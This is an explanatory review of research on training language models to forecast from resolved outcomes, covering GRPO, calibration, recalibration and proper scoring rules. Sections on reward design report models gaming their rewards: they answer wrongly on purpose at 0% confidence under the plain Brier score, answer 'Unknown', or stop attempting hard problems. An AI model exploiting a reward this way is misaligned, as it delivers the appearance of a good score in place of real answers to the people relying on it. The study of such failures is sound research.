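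The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems' scores on ForecastBench are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, disputes what this means. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the benchmark's "market questions" can be answered from sports databases or climate records, and that an AI system may score well by reusing the market prices it sees. *The Copier Line* compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they were shown, and found that 442 scored worse than the prices and none demonstrably beat them.

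## Does training on resolved questions make a model a better forecaster?

Training on resolved questions usually makes a language model better at forecasting new ones. On yes-or-no questions, most of the gain comes from better calibration, and a simple correction formula can often achieve about as much. Discrimination also improves, most clearly in a model trained to search for evidence as well as forecast. Researchers have rarely retrained a model repeatedly on fresh outcomes, and in the best example so far, the second round helped less than the first.

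### The training loop

In outcome training, the developer changes the model's weights, which affect everything the model does, whereas notes help an agent only after it reads them. Outcome training has five steps.

1. Choose events that happened after the model's original training data ends, so that it can't simply remember the answers.
2. Give the model a question about one of these events, with only the evidence available before a chosen date.
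3. Have the model reason and forecast several times. Its answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random.
4. Score each forecast against the outcome.
5. Adjust the weights so that the reasoning behind above-average forecasts becomes more likely and the reasoning behind below-average ones less likely.

Steps 3 to 5 are the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method most of these studies use. Developers train on past events because waiting for new ones would take too long. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes an environment for this, in which an agent can go back to a past date and search only news published by then.

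Suppose a model forecasts an event four times, and each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the average of the four.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average if such events happen 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
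| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, training on its outcome pushes the model toward 90% when it happens, which is too high, and toward 60% when it doesn't, which is too low. A forecast of 70% earns the best reward only over many such questions.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the noise in yes-or-no outcomes affects training. He took math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. He then trained a small model on simulated yes-or-no outcomes instead of the answers. In one run, the model learned almost as well as a model trained on the real answers. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

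Levy therefore prefers to train on market prices, which are less noisy than single outcomes. But a model trained on prices will also learn the market's errors, such as the favorite-longshot bias.

### From choosing good examples to rewarding good forecasts

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues used outcomes in a simpler way in 2024. They had a model produce several forecasts with reasoning for each question, selected good ones by Brier score, and trained the model to imitate those, according to *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026).

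Training a model to imitate the best-scoring forecasts can make it overconfident unless the developer guards against this. If events have a 70% chance of happening and the model copies only the best-scoring forecast in the table above, it would copy 90% the seven times in ten that the event happens and 60% the other three. Its forecasts would average 81%.

In 2025, Turtel and other colleagues used reinforcement learning, which also penalizes bad forecasts. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket events, using the Brier score as the reward. This made the model substantially more accurate. The model worked from information collected in advance, so it didn't learn to search for its own.

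*Future-as-Label* used far fewer questions. Turtel and colleagues generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news published between July 2024 and January 2025, and had a separate model determine the outcomes from later news. They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on each question once, sampling four forecasts per question. They then tested it on questions from February 2025 onward, 500 from the same generator and 293 written by people for Metaculus.

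| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | ECE, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The untrained model was barely better than always forecasting 50%. After training, it beat a model seven times its size. Taking the median of several forecasts made little difference, so the training did more than reduce random variation.

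These experiments give clearer evidence of learning than most studies of people do, because the untrained model serves as the frozen copy in the first section's test.

As with ForecastCompass, the expected calibration error (ECE) gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from better calibration. On Metaculus, the miscalibration part of the Brier score fell by about 0.037 (0.218² − 0.104²), while the whole score fell by 0.068. By this estimate, calibration accounted for a little over half of the improvement on each set of questions.

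### Turning news articles into questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the model OpenForecaster on questions without a list of possible answers, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. Training on yes-or-no questions can reward bad reasoning, because a model can be right half the time by luck. A model is much less likely to name the right prime minister by luck.

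The questions came from 248,321 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another checked them.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Questions written | 744,963 |
| Valid, with a clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
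| After filtering by type of answer | 62,279 |
| Resolving after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, even though the instructions prohibited this. The checking model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search found the rest. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaked answers, it became worse at forecasting. It may have learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't work on real questions. After they removed the leaks, training improved the model. Applying all the filters improved it further, with only 10,000 questions.

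The final version was Qwen3-8B trained on the full set and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model received up to five news excerpts with each question, all from at least a month before the question resolved. The reward combined a form of the Brier score with a bonus for a correct answer.

The test had 302 questions from five different news outlets, all resolved between May and August 2025. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. It also gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, but fewer than some other large models. Training also helped models from other families. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points, though from a low starting point.

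The benefit depended on the kind of question. In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues compared three training sets of 20,000 questions, one open-ended, one yes-or-no and one mixed. The untrained model scored −0.009 on open-ended questions, where higher is better and making no forecast scores zero. Training on open-ended questions raised the score to 0.086, but training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The mixed set improved forecasts on both kinds.

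Training improved OpenForecaster's scores and made its probabilities more consistent on most checks, but it also made one kind of inconsistency worse. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening should give it a 30% chance of not happening. OpenForecaster broke this rule more than the untrained model did, by 46% on one measure.

### Does the order of the questions matter?

Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. A human forecaster uses January's outcomes to improve February's forecasts. If training on outcomes worked the same way, date order should have helped.

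The result suggests that the model learns general habits, such as how much to trust a news report, that don't depend on what happened most recently. Resolved questions therefore seem to work as a large set of examples whose order doesn't matter. But Chandak and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and they made such design decisions using a validation set of only 207 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit.

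The trained models' advantage also lasted at least a few months without further training. All the models became less accurate between the May and August questions, but the trained models remained more accurate than their untrained versions.

### Missed evidence and misread evidence

OpenForecaster received its news excerpts automatically, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an agent that has to find its own evidence. AlphaBet searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It can therefore err by missing relevant evidence or by drawing the wrong probability from what it finds.

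For a yes-or-no question, let *q* be the best possible forecast from all the news available on that date, *h* the best forecast from what the agent found, and *p* the forecast it gave. If no information leaks from the future, the avoidable part of the Brier score is, on average,

(*q* − *h*)² + (*h* − *p*)²

Ye and colleagues call the first part the information gap and the second the reporting gap. Suppose an agent misses an article that would have moved the best forecast to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. Without the article, the best forecast is 60%, so the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04. If the agent forecasts 75%, the reporting gap is 0.15² = 0.0225. The agent would remove the information gap by reading the article, and the reporting gap by better judging the evidence it already has.

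GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, was trained on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. The tests used events from March to May 2026. The Brier scores in the table add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they are higher than the yes-or-no scores above.

| Forecaster | Correct, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Correct, FutureX | Brier score, FutureX |
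|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| Untrained, with explicit beliefs and averaging | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
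| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

AlphaBet nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had received no such training. But on Forecast-Dojo it was still less accurate than market prices. The market's typical probability for the actual outcome was about 1.5 times AlphaBet's and about twice the untrained model's.

More than half of AlphaBet's improvement on Forecast-Dojo was possible without training. In the fourth row, the untrained model wrote down its current probabilities and evidence as it searched, and the researchers averaged four attempts. This lowered the Brier score by 0.060, while AlphaBet lowered it by 0.105. On FutureX, the same method achieved only about a quarter of AlphaBet's improvement.

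Training a model with OpenForecaster's method on 52,183 newly generated questions made its Forecast-Dojo score worse, whereas AlphaBet improved with only 1,028 events. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model got no practice in searching because the evidence was supplied during training. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. The answer format may also have hurt its score, because the model gave a probability for only one answer and the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

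Training on forecasts of each event from several dates also helped. The gain over training on a single date was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, and was 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so they are less useful for training than the same number of independent questions. But the model can still learn from them how much an event's probability should change as evidence arrives.

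Letting the agent carry notes from one date to the next did not help further. Ye and colleagues think this is because the training rewarded each forecast separately, so the agent got no reward for writing a note that helped later.

To measure the two kinds of error, they saved the articles found by the untrained and trained agents. They then had both models forecast from each set without further searching.

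| Model making the forecast | No articles | Untrained agent's articles | Trained agent's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles lowered the Brier score by 0.014 to 0.016, while better use of the same articles lowered it by 0.058 to 0.060. So about four-fifths of the improvement in this experiment came from how the model turned evidence into probabilities. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also forecast slightly better from the trained agent's articles, so the articles were more useful in general.

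Some of the improvement in the model's reported probabilities came from caution. With no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every option the same probability (0.771). The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities. It seems to have learned to give less extreme probabilities when it had little information. But AlphaBet improved at discrimination as well as calibration. The answer it rated most likely was right more often, and caution can't explain that, since making probabilities less extreme doesn't change which answer ranks first.

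### Would a correction formula do as well?

Comparing gains across papers doesn't show how much training adds beyond recalibration, because the papers use different questions and scoring. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) decline to rank systems across papers, partly because papers often omit details of the software around the model.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining and recalibration on the same 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. It measured discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

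One of their corrections, isotonic regression, replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when past forecasts were similar, without moving a higher forecast below a lower one, so it leaves the AUC almost unchanged. In the table, the trained 32B model is from *Future-as-Label* and the trained 8B model is OpenForecaster.

| Version | Brier score, Qwen3-32B | AUC, Qwen3-32B | Brier score, Qwen3-8B | AUC, Qwen3-8B |
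|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.185 | 0.633 |
| Untrained, recalibrated | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.141 | 0.638 |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.157 | 0.663 |
| Trained and recalibrated | 0.134 | 0.677 | 0.139 | 0.665 |

Recalibrating the untrained 32B model improved its Brier score as much as training did. For the 8B model, recalibration improved the score more than training. Once the trained and untrained versions were both recalibrated, training improved the Brier score by only 0.003 for the larger model and 0.002 for the smaller one. Nearly all of the improvement in Brier score on these questions therefore came from better calibration. Training raised the AUC only slightly.

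*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) provides similar evidence. A correction formula fitted separately in each subject area lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102. It lowered those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007, because they had little miscalibration left to correct.

Dai and colleagues' comparison gave recalibration an advantage, because they fitted the formula to recent questions from the same two platforms. They also tested the models on 3,208 Kalshi questions, which the formula hadn't been fitted to.

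| Version | Brier score, Qwen3-32B | ECE, Qwen3-32B | Brier score, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Untrained, recalibrated | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Untrained, with the Beta–Bernoulli calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

The old correction made calibration worse for both models. Retraining helped the 8B model but left the 32B model with worse forecasts than always saying 50%. The Kalshi questions were much harder: the models were on the right side of 50% about 60% of the time, instead of about 80%. A correction that works for one mix of questions may not work for another.

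Other studies also found that no single correction works everywhere. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that a model was overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions about economic data, so the researchers adjusted the correction for each source. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a fixed formula to move every forecast further from 50%, on the theory that language models stay too close to it. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

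### A calibrator that reads the question

The *Beta–Bernoulli calibrator* in the last row of the Kalshi table is Dai and colleagues' own method. It is a small language model (1 billion parameters) that reads the question and another model's forecast and produces a corrected forecast. Because it reads the question, it can lower an 80% forecast about one subject and raise an 80% forecast about another, whereas a formula based only on the probability would adjust both in the same way.

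The calibrator outputs a curve over all probabilities from 0% to 100%, built from *Beta distributions*. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). The average of the whole curve is the corrected forecast, and the curve's width shows how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points.

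Both curves give the event a 60% chance and receive the same score whether or not it happens, so the calibrator can't learn the right width from outcomes alone. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match human forecasts, using how much forecasters disagreed on Metaculus and how much the price had moved on Polymarket. The resulting width was a better guide to the size of the model's errors than the model's stated confidence.

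On the original 1,614 questions, the calibrator lowered the untrained 32B model's Brier score to 0.133 and raised its AUC to 0.686, both slightly better than the outcome-trained model's results. Adding the calibrator to the outcome-trained model gave a Brier score of 0.132 and an AUC of 0.694. Training the calibrator took only one graphics processor, while AlphaBet's main run took about 62 hours on a cluster of 136.

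But the calibrator was itself trained on the outcomes of 7,824 resolved questions, so its success isn't evidence against training on outcomes. When Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, without another model's forecast, it still scored 0.140, better than the 0.146 that Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored before recalibration. The calibrator had learned something about which kinds of events happen, as well as how to correct another model's forecasts.

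### Training again on new outcomes

All the models above had one period of training and then stayed fixed. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from a model in use, but *Future-as-Label* doesn't test it.

Chen and colleagues did retrain a model on new outcomes with EvoForesight, the daily-news system mentioned in the first section. A question's answer appears on the web soon after the event, so they save the evidence the agent gathers while the question is open. Once the outcome is known, they train the forecasting part of the system on the saved evidence and leave the searching part unchanged.

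In one experiment, researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash on its own successful forecasts in two rounds, as the set of questions grew from 600 to 1,000. Its Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 after the first round and to 0.630 after the second. A measure of error for numerical forecasts fell from 1.02 to 0.99 and then to 0.98.

Chen and colleagues describe these gains as building up from round to round. The Brier score did improve again in the second round, but by less than half as much as in the first, partly because the second round added fewer questions. The improvement per 100 new questions also fell, from 0.0025 to 0.0015. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would level off.

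The experiment also doesn't show that training in rounds helps in itself. The second version of the model had been trained on more questions as well as newer ones, and training once on all 1,000 might have worked just as well. Chandak and colleagues' result on date order suggests that it would have.

EvoForesight also builds a library of written advice without changing the model's weights. Over three rounds, the library drew on 88, 186 and then 262 records of the agent's work. The Brier score fell from 0.135 without the library to 0.128, 0.123 and 0.122, so the gains had almost stopped by the third round. Chen and colleagues argue that they slowed because later advice covered rarer subjects, which the test seldom included. The part of the system that judged the agent's work for the library didn't see how the questions resolved, so the improvement may come more from good general advice than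 from learning from outcomes.

Retraining again seems to have helped mainly with calibration. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the share of correct answers rose by only 1.3 percentage points for each of two models, while their scores for numerical ranges improved much more. Chen and colleagues also generated harder questions aimed at the agent's weaknesses. Training on these lowered the Brier score by a further 1.6% and raised the AUC by 2.7%. The choice of questions may therefore affect whether a model keeps getting better at discrimination.

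Researchers could test the value of newly resolved questions by training one copy of an already trained model on them and another copy on the same number of older questions not yet used in training. They would then compare the two copies on questions that resolve later.

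## When does outcome training make a model overconfident?

Outcome training makes a model overconfident if the reward ignores the probability that the model states. It can also cause overconfidence when the reward is a strictly proper score, because some training methods, including the standard form of GRPO, change the score before the model learns from it. OpenForecaster and AlphaBet were trained without the step that causes this problem.

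### Dividing by the spread

GRPO compares the rewards for several forecasts of the same event. It subtracts the group's average from each forecast's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much more or less likely training makes that forecast.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. It only makes each step smaller, by a quarter with four forecasts per group and by a sixteenth with 16.

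Dividing by the spread of the rewards puts questions on a common scale, so that those with large differences in reward don't dominate training. On a math problem with one right answer, that is all it does. But an event can turn out either way, and the rewards usually vary more for one outcome than for the other. The division therefore shrinks rewards more for the outcome where they vary more.

The four forecasts in the previous section's example show the effect. Their rewards have a spread of 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it doesn't. The table gives each forecast's advantage after the division, and its average advantage for an event with a 70% chance.

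| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average with the division | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.40 | +1.14 | −0.64 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.38 | +0.58 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.50 | −0.19 | +0.29 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +1.28 | −1.53 | +0.44 | −0.10 |

The 70% forecast has the best average without the division, as it should, but the 90% forecast has the best average with it. Before the division, a 90% forecast loses about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event happens. After the division, the loss is only 1.2 times the gain, which is too small a penalty when the event doesn't happen three times in ten.

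### A target that keeps moving

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out what the model learns to report instead of the true chance. Let *p* be the true chance. For a given forecast, let *a*₁ be its reward minus the group's average if the event happens, and *a*₀ the same difference if it doesn't. Without the division, the forecast's average advantage is

*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀

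Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the group's spreads in the two cases. With the division, the average advantage is approximately

(*p*/σ₁) × *a*₁ + ((1 − *p*)/σ₀) × *a*₀

Apart from a constant factor, this is what training without the division would produce if the event's chance were

target = (*p*/σ₁) / (*p*/σ₁ + (1 − *p*)/σ₀)

The target equals *p* only if the two spreads are equal.

Suppose the true chance is 70% and the model's forecasts already cluster near 70%, where training should leave them. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast *f* by a small amount *d* gains about 2(1 − *f*)*d* if the event happens and loses about 2*fd* if it doesn't. Near 70%, the two spreads therefore stand in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7. The logarithmic score gives the same ratio. The target becomes

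(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 84.5%

When forecasts lie close together, the target's odds are simply the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. If the model correctly forecasts 70%, this squares the odds and gives a target of 84%, the same change that the correction with γ = 2 made to a crowd's 70%. The crowd's forecast needed raising because it was too cautious, but the model's was already right.

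As the model moves toward 84.5%, the target moves further away:

| Forecasts cluster near | Target when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|
| 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 96.7% | 98.6% |

Training first moves the forecast in the right direction, because the spreads are equal at 50%, but the forecast doesn't stop at 70%. It continues to the most extreme value the model can give. The forecast for an event with a 55% chance reaches the same limit more slowly, and forecasts for events with less than a 50% chance move toward zero.

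### What happened in the experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes". Their model was only a set of adjustable numbers that determined its forecast for each category, between 1% and 99%. After training with standard GRPO, it forecast 99% for every category where the chance of "yes" was above 50% and 1% for every category where it was below 50%.

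They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of real gene experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in others, and it was tested on genes that were not in the training data. In both experiments, the reward was the logarithmic score.

| Method | ECE, simulated | AUC, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, genes | AUC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
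|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO are two other reinforcement-learning methods. RLOO compares each forecast's reward with the average of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a separate network's estimate. Neither divides by the spread, and both produced well-calibrated models.

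The calibration error on the simulated questions is about what the theory predicts. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those above 50% average 75%, so if a model forecasts 99% for all of them, about 75% of those events happen. These forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Someone who knew the true chances would score 0.167.

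This overconfidence doesn't change accuracy, because the forecasts stay on the same side of 50%. It does lower the AUC, because a model that assigns 99% to every likely event can't rank a 95% chance above a 60% chance.

In the gene run, the score on held-out questions started falling early, so a developer who watched it would have noticed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see what forecasts the model would settle on. Their figure of 0.292 therefore overstates the harm to a developer who stops training when that score is highest.

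### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. The target for each outcome is its true chance divided by the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the targets add up to 100%. In the table, the same true chances lead to very different targets when the spreads differ.

| Outcome | True chance | Target if the spreads are 1 : 2 : 3 | Target if the spreads are 5 : 3 : 2 |
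|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 33% |
| B | 30% | 21% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 9% | 33% |

In theory, standard GRPO doesn't always cause overconfidence. It divides by the spread of the rewards, which makes forecasts too extreme when the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. When they have larger spreads, the division can flatten the forecasts or make the model favor a less likely outcome.

This happened in practice. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the logarithmic score in another. The table shows Brier scores for 3,188 Forecast-Dojo forecasts after 39 training steps.

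| Reward in training | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Unusable answers with the division | Unusable answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division made the model worse. Unusable answers, which each received the worst possible score of 2, explain some of the decline in the run with the Brier reward, but not the decline in the run with the logarithmic reward. In that run, the model scored worse than it would have by giving every option the same probability (0.771).

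Among answers usable in both runs of each pair, most of the damage was to calibration rather than discrimination. The model's probabilities were too extreme, but its top answer was right about as often.

The mathematical argument assumes that all the forecasts in a group use the same evidence. In the experiment, GLM-4.5-Air searched for evidence separately on each attempt, and the division still did harm under these more realistic conditions.

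Smaller changes by developers can also make a proper score improper. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if an event happens after a forecast of 0%, so Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. They show that this makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance gets a better expected score by reporting 0%.

### Accuracy, the Brier score or both

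Leaving out the division doesn't help if the reward is wrong. On open-ended questions, a model chooses an answer and states the probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for training OpenForecaster, all without the division. In the table, *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *f* is the stated probability. The last column gives the average reward for an answer with a chance *p* of being right when the model states *f* = *p*.

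| Reward | Formula | Average if *f* = *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | *c* | *p* |
| Brier alone | 2*cf* − *f*² | *p*² |
| Sum of the two | *c* + 2*cf* − *f*² | *p* + *p*² |

"Brier alone" is the same as *FutureSim*'s score for a single answer, where making no forecast earns zero.

Training on accuracy alone gives the model no reason to state an honest probability, since *f* doesn't appear in the formula. On the validation questions, the model trained this way had a negative Brier-type score, which is worse than making no forecast. Training on Brier alone corrected this and improved accuracy somewhat. Training on the sum of the two improved accuracy further and did just as well on the Brier-type score.

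The model trained on Brier alone also answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of its responses, compared with about 4% for the model trained on the sum.

An honest guess should still score slightly better than "Unknown" under Brier alone. Such a guess earns 0.01 on average if it has a 10% chance of being right, compared with zero for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues think this small reward discourages the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions.

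Overconfidence may make the problem worse, because a very overconfident guess loses reward on average, as in *FutureSim*. A model that says 30% for answers that are right 10% of the time loses 0.03 per guess, so "Unknown" earns more. The model could avoid this loss by lowering its probabilities or by giving up on the question. Under the sum, the same guess earns 0.07, and the model would have to say more than 43% before "Unknown" earned more.

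The accuracy bonus doesn't give the model a reason to exaggerate. Once the model has chosen an answer, the bonus is the same whatever probability it states. Under the sum, the average reward is

*p* + *p*² − (*f* − *p*)²

which is highest when *f* = *p*. The sum is therefore still strictly proper for the stated probability. The bonus only increases the reward for finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

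### When a proper score rewards wrong answers

The score that Chandak and colleagues call the Brier score already includes an accuracy bonus. The plain Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, gives −(1 − *f*)² for a right answer and −*f*² for a wrong one, where *f* is the stated probability that the answer is right. It is strictly proper, but an honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being right scores −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% scores zero, which beats any honest answer that might be wrong.

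Yes-or-no questions about future events don't have this loophole, because the model can't choose which event to forecast. Chandak and colleagues used the plain Brier score for these questions.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested how far the accuracy bonus can shrink before the loophole returns. They studied rewards of the form

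*c* − *k*(*c* − *f*)²

where a larger *k* gives more weight to calibration relative to accuracy. With *k* = 1, this is Brier alone, which is also the reward in RLCR, a method for training models to state their confidence. With *k* = ½, it is half of Chandak and colleagues' sum, and halving a reward doesn't change which answer is best.

Tan and colleagues prove that a model has no incentive to answer wrongly as long as *k* is at most 1, so both of these rewards are safe. With *k* = 2, an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. Combining accuracy with the logarithmic score at full weight is riskier still, because the average is then negative when *p* is below about 65%.

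They trained small models on math problems and on questions about supplied documents, without dividing by the spread. For one set of questions, they removed two documents at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B answered correctly after training.

| Reward | Documents removed, easy | Documents removed, medium | Documents removed, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, medium |
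|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Plain Brier score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| *k* = 1 (Brier alone) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% |

With the plain Brier score as the reward, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers. With *k* = 2, it gave up on answering correctly more often when questions were harder, as the theory predicts. But the model didn't always learn to exploit the reward this way. On hard BigMath problems, where it was right only about a third of the time, *k* = 2 barely reduced its accuracy. A reward that works on one set of questions may therefore fail on another.

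Rewarding the Brier score alone did about as well as rewarding accuracy alone in these tests, even on questions the model got right only 20% of the time. So this reward doesn't generally seem to cause "Unknown" answers like OpenForecaster's, and question difficulty can't fully explain them. The studies also used different models and training data, and Tan and colleagues didn't test forecasting.

### Penalizing overconfidence more heavily

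Strictly proper rewards can differ in how much they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes both equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of *f* for a right answer and *f* + ln(1 − *f*) for a wrong one, where *f* is the stated confidence. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05.

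Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards from accuracy alone to this one. Models trained with rewards nearer the accuracy end tended to be more overconfident. The pattern held across three models and several datasets, with one exception that they attribute to badly formatted answers. Consistent with this, OpenForecaster was poorly calibrated when trained for accuracy alone.

However, the reward that penalized overconfidence most heavily also lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on medium DeepMath problems from 39.4% to 22.6%, although in theory it gives no incentive to answer wrongly. When an answer has a small chance *p* of being right, a model that honestly reports *p* receives an average reward of only about *p*²/2, half as much as under Brier alone. The model may have stopped attempting hard problems because a right answer added too little reward, which is also why OpenForecaster answered "Unknown".

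## Does calibration learned from forecasts carry over to other questions?

A small language model trained on forecasts also became better calibrated on general-knowledge and science questions. Training another small model on questions with known answers improved its calibration in unfamiliar subjects, but left large errors there. Both results apply only to short answers.

Transfer matters because most questions people ask a model don't resolve on a set date. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, or why a program keeps crashing, needs to know how far to trust the answer, but later news won't show whether it was right. If training on the outcomes of news events also improves calibration on questions like these, it could be useful beyond forecasting.

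### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty is about the world. On Monday, someone who has read everything about Saturday's match may still only be able to give the home team a 70% chance of winning.

A model can also be uncertain whether its answer is right even when the facts are settled. For example, the Oceanography Society gave its Jerlov Award to Annick Bricaud in 2018, so a model that names a winner for that year is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability of such an answer being right is 0 or 1, but that a model with limited information or computing power can still have good reason to be unsure.

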